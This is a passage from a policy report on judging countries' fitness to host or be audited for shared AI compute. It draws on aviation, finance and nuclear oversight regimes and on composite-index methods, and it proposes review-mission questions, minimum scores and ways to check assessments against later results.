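| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that follow the international standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An agency with clear functions, money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
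| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before anyone may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving problems | Deadlines, follow-up and penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

A government sets up the first five elements and uses them to carry out the last three. Over the decade, average scores rose by 9.6 points for the first five but only 3.7 for the last three. In 2024, West and Central African states averaged 83% for legislation, close to the 85% average in ICAO's Europe and North Atlantic region. For resolving safety problems, they averaged 36%, compared with 70% in Europe and the North Atlantic. A comparison of aviation laws alone would have made the two regions' regulators look about equally good.

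The overall percentage also weights subjects oddly. Every question counts the same, and the current list has 198 questions on the airworthiness of aircraft but only 13 on the organisation of the aviation authority. If all 851 questions applied, a state could fail all 13 and lose about 1.5 percentage points. Each question is marked all or nothing, so a state that meets four of a question's five requirements scores no better on it than one that meets none. ICAO now calculates separate scores for the last three elements and for the "priority" questions that matter most to operational safety.

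Scores can be very out of date. In the cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year, and every member had to host at least one. In 2025 it carried out only 20 activities of all kinds and postponed seven others, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that rate, visiting every member would take nearly ten years, even if every activity were a full audit. Scores can change a lot between audits, rising by an average of 21 points in 50 repeat audits and falling by an average of 15 in 39 others. ICAO's figures do not separate real change from differences between audit teams. ICAO is considering an age limit for results but has not decided on one.

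The delays are partly due to limited funding. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) lists 114 auditors and describes a programme that depends on staff lent by governments. In ICAO's separate programme of security audits, states asked to postpone about 30% of the audits planned for 2022–2024, often at short notice, as ICAO (2025) complained to its members. A government that expects a bad result therefore has some control over when it is audited. Problems may also stay open for years after auditors find them. In 2025, auditors recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985.

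It is hard to prove that a higher score makes flying safer. ICAO credits the audits, along with better technology and other measures, for the long fall in fatal accidents. But such accidents are now so rare that the figures vary widely from year to year. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Known violations of a compute treaty would probably be rarer still, so it would be a long time before anyone could check an auditability score against results.

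### Finance: separate grades for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gives each country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, assessors compare the country's laws and regulations with 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, using evidence such as investigations, convictions and confiscated money. They grade effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low.

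Countries score much higher on their laws than on how well they apply them. FATF (2022) pooled the reports on 120 jurisdictions completed by December 2021 and found that 76% had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. While 52% had adequate laws for identifying a company's real owners, only 9% applied them effectively. Company ownership reporting is probably the closest parallel to a chip register, because in both cases private firms must report ownership that some would rather hide, and an agency has to check what they report.

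Part of the gap comes from how FATF collected the data. It updated the technical grades when countries passed new laws but took the effectiveness grades from the original visits, some of which were years old, so a country that reformed after its visit would get credit for the new law but not for any results.

Belgium complied fully or largely with 33 of the 40 recommendations but got "moderate" for nine of the 11 outcomes and "substantial" for the other two, according to ACAMS (2025), a professional association for financial-crime specialists. Assessors gave both sets of grades in a single evaluation, so timing cannot explain the gap. Belgium is a rich country with long-established courts and regulators, so a newer agency in charge of AI chips could well show a wider gap.

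The Basel Institute on Governance puts average effectiveness worldwide at 28% on FATF's measure, down from 30% in 2021. The average may have fallen only because weaker countries were assessed later. Over 80% of FATF's own members had a substantial or high grade for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of countries that belong only to the regional bodies.

FATF has more power over governments than ICAO's auditors do, because it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious deficiencies. Being listed can put off foreign investors and, according to the Basel Institute on Governance, has pushed some of the weakest performers to improve. But the quickest way for a country to look better is to pass a law, and FATF itself criticises many countries for taking a "tick box" approach.

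Politics can also affect the result. Member governments discuss and adopt each report together, so a country's allies and rivals both have a say. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia over the next two years, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

FATF is slow too. Its fourth round of assessments started in 2013 and had covered 59% of jurisdictions by the end of 2021. The fifth round has a shorter cycle, and FATF (2025) says countries will get a list of key actions with deadlines. That should reduce compliance that exists only on paper, provided assessors check for results as well as new laws when they return.

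### Nuclear energy: review missions and national accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries prepare for their first nuclear power station. It divides the preparations into 19 "infrastructure issues", hardly any of which concern the reactor itself:

- government and law: national position, management, legal framework, regulatory framework, stakeholder involvement
- safety and security: nuclear safety, radiation protection, safeguards, nuclear security, emergency planning, environmental protection
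- resources: funding, electrical grid, staff, site, domestic industry, procurement
- materials: fuel cycle, radioactive waste

The country first evaluates itself on these issues. It then invites a team of IAEA staff and outside experts, who interview officials for about a week and say whether each issue needs significant action, minor action or none. The team gives no total score or pass mark. The IAEA has run more than 30 of these missions since 2009.

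The IAEA's requirements for a country on each issue depend on which of three milestones it has reached: being ready to commit to nuclear power, to invite bids or negotiate a contract, or to operate the plant. Staged requirements would also suit hosts of shared compute well. A host might reasonably sign an agreement before it has trained operators, as long as it has a funded plan to train them, but the operators should be in place before foreign users send any data.

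These missions are voluntary, and the country can stop the IAEA from publishing the report. That makes them less useful to outsiders, although officials may be more willing to admit a weakness to advisers than to examiners whose grades could deter investors.

Visiting experts can also miss a serious problem. In 2007 a similar IAEA mission reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The mission found a comprehensive legal framework and recommended, among other things, clarifying how the regulator and a separate safety commission divided their work. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the power company. A ministry whose main aim is to attract data centres could have the same conflict of interest if it also ran the chip register.

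The IAEA relies on national institutions for safeguards, its checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The model agreement of the early 1970s requires each country to run a national system of accounting and control:

1. Operators measure the nuclear material at each site and record every change.
2. A national authority checks these records and reports the totals to the IAEA.
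3. IAEA inspectors verify the reports independently, with their own measurements.

The agreement requires the IAEA to consider how well the national system works when deciding how much to inspect. A country can therefore expect fewer visits if it keeps good records, which gives it a reason to do so. A compute agreement could offer the same incentive at very little cost.

Good national accounts can miss what a government doesn't declare, as Iraq showed. Before 1991, inspectors found Iraq's declared nuclear material in order while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement, approved in 1997, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. A review of the agency that keeps the chip register would have the same weakness, because a government can hide a secret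 cluster from a competent agency.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization based on the aviation and finance models. The organisation would certify that a country meets agreed minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation would check the regulators. This would let countries with leading AI companies keep foreign inspectors away from most of their secrets. A country with no inspectors of its own could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

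Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A member that did not apply these bans could lose its own certificate. In international enforcement, governments usually have to agree before they punish anyone. Trager and colleagues argue that this arrangement reverses the problem, because governments would have to agree in order to avoid punishing a country.

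The import ban looks very hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. Refusing to export chips is much more practical, but only the countries that control the supply could do it. Few governments seem likely to ban American or Chinese goods because a regulator in Washington or Beijing had failed a review. ICAO has at least been willing to name a large country. At the end of 2024, Russia was one of six states with unresolved "significant safety concerns", along with Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia and Zimbabwe. But a published concern harms a government far less than a trade ban would.

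Another objection is that the organisation would cover only civilian AI. Military and civilian projects can use the same chips, so a government could take a cluster out of the organisation's reach by putting it under the defence ministry. FATF's results suggest that if a certificate gave access to markets, governments would hurry to pass the required laws, but many would probably do much less to enforce them.

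Trager and colleagues acknowledged the risks that states might use monitoring to obtain a leading company's technology, or use the organisation for political ends. The plan also needs a consensus on minimum standards, which did not exist in 2023. They suggested starting with a small group of countries if necessary, and wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first such summit in November 2023, but three years later no organisation of this kind exists.

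One of their smaller recommendations, more relevant to compute, was to explore a register of who owns specialised AI hardware, with a unique identifier for each device. A small group of countries could start one without agreeing on standards for AI models. Reviewers could then judge each national agency by how well it kept its part of the register.

### What the 24-country assessment shows

No international body yet sends missions to check whether national agencies can account for AI compute. The closest substitute is a desk study that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The organisation published the study in November 2026. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each.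 The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers (%) | Weakest indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51 | Resources and capacity to implement | 7 of 24 |
| Risk monitoring and response | 44 | Registering and auditing AI assets | 6 of 24 |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41 | Cross-border notification and exercises | 7 of 24 |
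| Verification and compliance | 36 | Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34 | Limits on deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27 | Data, supply chains and open-source AI | 5 of 24 |

The percentages are shares of ratings, not of countries. Verification and compliance has three indicators, so the 24 countries received 72 ratings, and 26 of them were in the top two tiers. The weakest indicator under institutions covers money, staff and implementation. As in aviation and finance, governments find it easier to create an institution than to make full use of it.

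The most relevant result for auditability is that only ten countries had stable arrangements for independent verification and continuing review. Some officials or accredited bodies in those countries are probably used to asking AI companies for evidence. That would help in an audit of compute, but the result does not show whether anyone has counted the chips.

The six countries with stable arrangements for "AI asset registration" are not necessarily ready for a chip audit either. The indicator covers registers of AI systems and algorithms, along with logs, inspections and anomaly detection, so a government could have a complete list of the country's AI systems without knowing where any of its AI chips are.

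The researchers accepted only rules that specifically address AI or mention it explicitly, which excludes some of the evidence that matters most for compute. The EU's register of data centres, which is part of energy law, would presumably not count, nor would a law that admits chemical-weapons inspectors to private factories. A country could therefore do badly in this study and still have useful experience of making data centres report and of letting foreign inspectors in.

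Relying on public documents causes errors in both directions. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the listed sources, so they may have marked down governments that publish little. Other ratings may be too generous, because a country can reach the second-highest tier for independent verification with a voluntary certification scheme and a rule that requires periodic reassessment, even if there is no record of a reassessment. The study is stricter about incident reporting, where the second-highest tier requires an official record of a real incident that the authorities received or handled.

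The sample leaves out several important host countries, including Finland, the Netherlands, Malaysia and Kazakhstan. The writing group works mainly at Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries assessed. Readers can allow for that because the criteria are public and anyone can repeat the search.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, also use documents to compare policy in seven countries and the EU. They tie each score to the legal provision that supports it and record what evidence is missing, which makes mistakes easier to find. They state that their scores do not measure enforcement. Studies like these two are a sensible way to prepare for a visit, since a team that has already read the laws can spend its time on how officials apply them.

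### Questions for a compute review mission

A mission would need far fewer than 851 questions, because it would examine one small agency and a handful of sites. The eight questions below follow ICAO's critical elements, with additions from finance and nuclear energy. Each needs one grade for the rules and another for practice, as in FATF's method.

| Question | Rules: read before the visit | Practice: see during the visit |
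|---|---|---|
| Can the agency make private companies report their chips? | The law, and whether it covers chip owners as well as building operators | Reports from the past year, and what happened to a company that reported late |
| Does it know where the chips are? | What the register records and how often it is updated | The register's entry for a site that the team picks that morning, compared with the racks |
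| Is it independent of those who promote data centres? | Who appoints its head and sets its budget | A decision that went against a large operator or a ministry |
| Can its inspectors do the work? | Posts, vacancies, qualifications and pay | An ordinary inspection, with the team watching |
| Does it inspect without waiting for a complaint? | The yearly inspection plan | The last ten inspection reports, and how much notice each site had |
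| Does it resolve the problems it finds? | Deadlines and penalties | The oldest open case and the last fine that a company paid |
| Can it admit foreign inspectors and protect secrets? | Rights of entry, and penalties for leaks | A rehearsal at a private site |
| Does the country keep its promises to foreign users? (hosts only) | The hosting agreement and the emergency-powers law | Hours promised and delivered, and the file on the last interruption |

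Sweden's patchy reporting to the EU's data-centre register shows why the first question needs two grades. Sweden would score well on the rules, which are EU law, but a mission would have to ask the agency for its list of sites to find out how many of those missing from the register were required to report.

Few countries have a law on registering chips, so most have no practice to show yet. The team should mark those answers "untested" rather than "failed", and look at the nearest equivalent. The office that handles chemical-weapons inspections can show how the country treats foreign inspectors, and the export-control agency can show whether it follows up on missing goods. A rehearsal would be better evidence than the record of either agency.

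ICAO's troubles with postponement suggest that the agreement, not the government under review, should set the date of a visit, and that any delay should be public. The grades should also expire, and two years seems a reasonable limit. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about sixfold in two years and sixteenfold in three. An agency that coped well at the time of the visit could then be responsible for far more hardware with the same staff.

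Missions at that pace would be affordable. If 30 countries took part and each had a visit every two years, there would be 15 missions a year. With six people on each team, and four weeks of work per person including preparation and the report, the missions would take 360 working weeks a year, or about eight full-time staff. The programme would need a larger pool of part-time experts, though, so that nobody had to review their own country.

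## Combining the evidence into a judgement

By this stage an assessor has a long file on each candidate country, with chip counts, grid agreements, statutes, security tests and perhaps a review mission's grades. The governments choosing a host usually want something much shorter. A common solution is a composite index, a single score made by scaling, weighting and adding several indicators. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) traces the idea of an AI index to a 2017 proposal by Yoav Shoham, which led to the first Stanford AI Index later that year. Several competing indexes have appeared since.

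### Scaling, missing data, weights and sums

Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote the standard handbook on building composite indices. Compilers choose indicators, fill gaps in the data, put the numbers on a common scale, weight them and add them up. The choices made at each step can change which country ranks first.

Scaling is necessary because megawatts and court ratings have different units. IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, from the International Monetary Fund, uses the most common formula:

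scaled score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Min-max scaling gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1. This works badly when one country is far ahead, as in AI compute. Suppose national totals range from 1 MW to 20,000 MW. A country with 1,000 MW scores 0.05 and one with 100 MW scores 0.005, so both appear unready, although the first could be an excellent host. Taking logarithms first raises their scores to about 0.70 and 0.46, but makes the leader's advantage look modest.

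Index compilers also decide whether to divide figures by population. In Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), Singapore does especially well on per-person figures. Partners who need a 30 MW site should look at total spare power, because the site needs the same amount of power regardless of population.

Missing data are harder to handle. The IMF withholds a country's score on a dimension if fewer than a quarter of the variables are available. Its innovation dimension lists six indicators, so two would be enough. Under this rule, Taiwan received no overall score in December 2024 because the IMF had too little data on its digital infrastructure, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

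Other compilers fill gaps in the data. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index replaced most missing values with the average for countries in the same region and income group. That may be tolerable for a world map, but a candidate host that published nothing about its security would get the average for its region and income group. The Blavatnik School of Government leaves gaps unfilled in its index of public administration, but this also involves an assumption. If a country scores 80 on two indicators and has no data on a third, its average is 80, as if the third score were 80 too. An assessor choosing a host should record missing values as "unknown" and try to find them.

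JRC's *Step 6* (2018), training material from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the weights in an average express trade-offs, not importance. If compute has a weight of 35% and auditability 10%, one extra point on compute makes up for 3.5 points lost on auditability. Someone who chose 35% because "compute matters a lot" may not have intended that trade-off.

Equal weights also involve a trade-off, because weighting dimensions equally can leave their indicators with unequal weights. The IMF gives its four dimensions equal weight, but it lists ten indicators under digital infrastructure and two under regulation and ethics. If each dimension's score is a simple average of its indicators, the number of fixed telephone lines counts for 2.5% of the total and each regulatory indicator counts for 12.5%.

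Most indices add up with the ordinary arithmetic mean, under which scores of 0 and 10 are as good as 5 and 5, as the guide *Aggregation* points out. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root:

geometric mean of five scores = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅)^(1/5)

The geometric mean penalises uneven results. Caperna's *Step 6* gives the example of a country with scores of 10, 8.6 and 1.4. Adding a point to the weakest score raises the geometric mean by 20%, while adding it to the 8.6 raises it by only 4%. The arithmetic mean rises by 5% either way. One drawback is that a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and on every indicator the IMF's scaling formula gives at least one country a zero.

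### What the main indices measure

None of the main indices was designed to choose hosts or audit sites. The closest is the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023), which used 25 indicators in seven categories to compare 55 countries. Its topics include servers, supercomputers, power cuts, cables and training courses, and it covers ordinary computing as well as AI. The 2024 edition dropped seven indicators that were weak drivers of compute or closely tracked others, and added four, including clean energy and energy independence.

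Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the latest index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Earlier editions assessed whether governments could use AI in public services. The new one covers the many ways a government can use AI to benefit the public, including through the wider economy. China rose from 23rd to 8th, and Iida and colleagues think it probably belongs higher. Because the index's method and scope both changed, we can't tell from the two ranks how much China itself changed.

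In February 2026, the OECD launched its own index, which tracks how far member countries carry out its recommendations on AI policy. The OECD states that the index is neither a ranking nor a measure of overall AI readiness. The IMF likewise advises against using its index to rank countries.

| Index | Coverage | Purpose | Main gap for choosing hosts or audit sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | 67 countries (2024) | A country's access to compute | Guarantees to foreign users; access for inspectors |
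| Iida and colleagues | 195 countries, 69 indicators | Government's ability to use AI for the public's benefit | Guarantees to foreign users; access for inspectors |
| IMF | 174 countries, as of 2023 | Preparedness to adopt AI | No indicator for chips, data centres or electricity |
| OECD (2026) | OECD members, 28 indicators | Progress on the OECD's AI recommendations | Candidate hosts outside the OECD, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates |

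A purpose-built index would run short of data, because few governments know how much AI compute they have.

The existing indices also disagree. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven of them and found an average correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, China's 31 and the United States' four. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in years and samples. The exact figures may be unreliable, since one of the paper's charts counts 306 countries outside Latin America, far more than exist.

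The Oxford Insights and IMF scores were an exception, with a correlation of 0.93, probably because both reflect the same underlying things, such as national wealth and competent administration. A country that does well on both has therefore not passed two independent tests of its fitness to host.

### Three invented countries

Three hypothetical countries illustrate the effect of these choices. Country A has huge AI campuses and plenty of electricity, but weak courts, poor security and no chip register. Country B is fairly good in all of these areas. Country C has strong institutions but hardly any chips.

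| Score out of 100 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Infrastructure | 85 | 60 | 55 |
| Law | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Security | 35 | 65 | 80 |
| Auditability | 30 | 70 | 85 |
| **Total: equal weights** | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| **Total: 35% on each of the first two, 10% on the rest** | 71.75 | 59 | 47.75 |
| **Total: geometric mean** | 50.3 | 62.5 | 50.2 |

With equal weights, B and C tie and A comes last. With the second set of weights, A wins easily. Smaller changes in the weights also change the winner. Let *w* be the weight on each of compute and infrastructure, with the remainder split evenly among the other three. C comes first if *w* is below 20%, B if it is between 20% and about 25%, and A if it is higher. A committee could make any of the three win with weights that look reasonable.

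The IMF tested its own index with a statistical method of combining indicators and got equivalent results, so the choice of method evidently matters less for that index. This would be expected if most countries each score similarly across its indicators. Choosing a host is different, because a country can have a gigawatt of spare power but no law on access to foreign data.

B scores highest on the geometric mean, which seems sensible, but C comes out level with A. The mean penalises C for having few chips as severely as it penalises A for its weak institutions, although the partners may be about to bring the chips. If C doubled its compute score to 20, its geometric mean would rise from 50.2 to 57.6, whereas adding ten points to its law score would raise the mean only to 51.3. The measure would therefore give C's government good reason to buy chips that the partners don't need.

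A minimum score of 50 on law, security and auditability excludes A, whatever the weights. This fits the decision better, because extra megawatts do not help a foreign user whose data the host has seized. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* tells compilers to consider whether a surplus on one indicator should make up for a deficit on another. A surplus elsewhere generally should not make up for a deficit in law, security or auditability.

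### Different minimums for different roles

The minimums have to depend on the role. Applied to the invented countries, four profiles might look like this:

| Role | Minimum scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 50 on infrastructure, law, security and auditability; none on compute | B and C qualify |
| Remote user | 50 on network links, skills and the law on sending data abroad | The five scores are too broad to tell |
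| Audited country | None for joining; a low auditability score means more inspections | All three join, and inspectors visit A most |
| Auditing country | 50 on specialist staff and on keeping secrets | The five scores do not cover staff |

Excluding A from a monitoring agreement because of its low score would be a serious mistake. A has the most compute and the worst records, so it is the country the others most need to check. Its score of 30 is therefore a reason both to disqualify it as a host and to send inspectors there, which a single ranking cannot show.

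For the remote user, "infrastructure" combines electricity, network links and skills, so the assessor has to go back to the separate indicators. Levy Yeyati proposes a similar index for general AI readiness, with common foundations and optional modules that each country selects to match its priorities. The partners should select the modules when choosing a host, because a candidate would prefer the ones on which it looks best.

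A minimum of 50 also needs a definite meaning, or the argument over weights will simply turn into an argument over whether a country deserves 48 or 52. Prabhakar and colleagues score national AI policies against ordered descriptions of what each level requires. For auditability, the levels could be:

- **0:** nobody has to report AI chips.
- **25:** only state bodies or building operators have to report them.
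- **50:** every owner has to report, and an agency may enter any site.
- **75:** the agency has inspected sites and resolved discrepancies within the past two years.
- **100:** outside inspectors have also checked the register against a random sample of chips and found it accurate.

A country cannot score above 50 on this scale through laws alone, because the scale adopts FATF's distinction between rules and results. Partners could ask for a score of 50 when a host signs an agreement and 75 before they send any sensitive data, similar to the IAEA's milestones for nuclear power.

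A single score is still useful. It can narrow 195 countries to a couple of dozen that deserve a closer look, provided nobody treats the shortlist as final. It can also help to rank candidates that have all passed the minimums, when the remaining differences are ones that partners would trade against each other, such as price and opening date. And an average is a reasonable way to show a parliament whether its country is improving, as long as the method stays the same.

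### Double counting, old data and margins of error

Indicators often overlap. Suppose an assessor uses the same rule-of-law rank for a third of the law score, a third of the security score and a third of the auditability score. If all five dimensions have equal weight, that rank makes up 20% of the total, as much as the whole compute dimension. An error in the rank would also pull all three scores in the same direction and make them appear to confirm one another.

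Dropping closely correlated indicators, as the Tony Blair Institute did, works well when scores are averaged but is riskier with minimum scores. Good laws and good enforcement may go together in most countries, but the assessor most needs to find the countries that have one without the other. It is safer to keep both indicators and use each in only one dimension.

Old data cause a different kind of error. The IMF uses the latest available year for each indicator, so one country's score can mix several years, and some of its education figures are ten-year averages. This does little harm for schooling, which changes slowly, but access to chips can change suddenly. An assessor who approved Malaysia as a host in October 2026 would have had to reassess it in November, when the United States introduced its licence requirement. Each piece of evidence should therefore carry a date and an expiry date,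 with evidence on export rules and threats of war expiring soonest.

Scores also need margins of error, which few readiness indices include beside their ranks. Suppose each of the invented scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two-thirds of the scores are within 8 points of the truth. A trails B by seven points on equal weights, but would still have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of really being ahead.

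B and C tied at 63, but the same margins separate them. B has about an 86% chance of truly meeting all four of the host's minimums, and C about 73%. Nearly all of C's risk comes from its infrastructure score of 55, which is close to the minimum. The assessor's next step is therefore to ask C's grid company for a signed connection date, since another week spent on C's courts, which are already excellent, would not change the judgement.

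### What happened to Doing Business

Once a score brings money or prestige, governments try to raise it, and some will take shortcuts. One example is the World Bank's Doing Business index, a yearly report from 2003 to 2019 on how easy national rules made it to run a company. The Bank soon added a ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies. India's government aimed for the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

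Some of the reforms behind such climbs were useful. But the Bank collected its data from one city in most countries and two cities in the largest ones, so India could get full credit for changes that reached only Delhi and Mumbai. A compute assessment that relied on a country's best data centre would have the same weakness, so the assessor should pick the site.

The index also described rules better than practice. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared its figures for how long permits and imports should legally take with what managers reported in the Bank's own surveys of firms. The legal times were a poor guide to the firms' experience.

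The index's compilers also caused problems. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile, whose rank had swung largely because the Bank had changed its method. The Bank suspended the index in 2020 over irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and cancelled it in September 2021. An outside law firm had found that staff, under pressure from the Bank's leadership, altered China's data so that the country ranked 78th instead of 85th. When they did so, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role.

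A body that picks hosts for AI compute could easily face similar pressure, because a candidate may also be one of its largest funders. It should separate the staff who score countries from those who raise money, and publish the evidence behind each score so outsiders can recalculate it. The Bank's replacement index, Business Ready, surveys firms as well as experts. It also drops the overall ranking, which governments had the most reason to influence, though they can still try to inflate their separate scores.

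AI indices already influence governments. Levy Yeyati calls this "investing for the index" and notes that a Saudi strategy aims to place the country among the top 15 in AI. Several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out. The evidence that they did so for the rankings is anecdotal, according to Levy Yeyati. *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023) argues that rankings have also steered governments towards competing for talent and away from other policies.

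### Poorer countries and staged entry

Minimum scores could exclude most poor countries from hosting. In Levy Yeyati's analysis, a country's income per person and whether it is in Latin America together account for 43% of the variation in the IMF's scores and 39% in Oxford Insights' scores. Hosting also brings contracts and trained engineers, so a country refused today may be no better prepared in five years. The governments that set the minimums will usually already meet them.

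These are serious objections, but lowering the minimums would pass the risk to the users. In a regional scheme the users are mostly poor too, and a leak from a neighbour's cluster could expose the records of a Malawian health ministry's patients. Assessors should not use income as a shortcut either. The World Bank found that some countries do much better on the IMF's index than their economies would predict, so assessors should test each candidate individually.

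A fairer arrangement would keep the minimums and let countries reach them in stages, with help:

1. The country joins as a remote user with a guaranteed number of computing hours. None of the host's minimums apply.
2. It hosts a small machine for public data and staff training. Four GB200 racks, which need about 0.8 MW, would do. The country must have a funded plan for meeting the full minimums.
3. It hosts larger and more sensitive work once an independent mission confirms that it meets them.

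This needs funding, without which countries would stay at the first stage. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a Compute Development Fund in 2023, with a reserve of chips as collateral for investment and a corps of advisers to help countries build and use compute. At a 2025 panel described in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Fabio Steibel of Brazil's ITS Rio institute suggested a "GAVI for AI", named after the alliance that has widened access to vaccines since 2000. Gavi asks governments to pay a growing share of the cost as they become richer, which would suit compute as well.

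Any country that falls short should get a written list of the requirements it missed, the likely cost of meeting each one, who will pay, and the date of the next assessment. Money cannot close some gaps, such as a hostile neighbour or the lack of an American export licence, and it is kinder to tell the government so before it builds anything.

### Comparing the scores with later results

Saisana (2008) lists two steps that come after adding up an index: checking how robust the results are, and comparing them with other variables. General AI readiness is hard to check this way because people disagree about what a "ready" country should achieve. Readiness to host or audit is easier to check, since the agreement states what the country has to deliver. An assessor can turn each score into a prediction before the partners sign, and check it two years later.

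| Dimension | Prediction | Evidence after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The site opens within three months of the agreed date | Date of the first completed user job |
| Law | Partners receive at least 95% of the promised hours | The users' own logs |
| Security | A test team fails to copy the model weights | The test team's report |
| Auditability | The agency explains every missing chip within 60 days | The inspectors' case files |

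The evidence should come from users and inspectors wherever possible, because the host has an interest in the result. The Bank's surveys of firms were valuable for the same reason.

Each prediction needs a probability, so that partners can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The assessors' forecasts should also have to score better than a simple baseline, such as a forecast based only on income per person. If they don't, the assessment has added little to the choice of host.

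Assessors will have few cases to learn from. Suppose they give each of ten hosts a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 70%. At least nine of the ten will still succeed about 15% of the time, which would make the assessors' estimates look very accurate. Pooling several predictions for each host helps somewhat, but a single war or bankruptcy can make all of a host's predictions fail together.

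A harder problem is that rejected countries produce no results, so if A never hosts anything, nobody finds out whether excluding it was right. The small machines in the second stage of entry would partly solve this by providing a record for countries near or below the minimums. Commercial data centres in rejected countries could also provide some evidence, at least on power and opening dates.

Partners can start testing without waiting for any of this. Two teams could score the same country separately. If their scores differed by 20 points, a minimum score of 50 would mean very little. Researchers could also score the countries that applied to host EuroHPC's first supercomputers, using only evidence from before the 2019 decision. They could then compare the scores with the chosen sites' opening dates and the computing hours those sites delivered. They would need to set the scoring rules before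 looking up the results, because it is easy to design a method that fits outcomes they already know.
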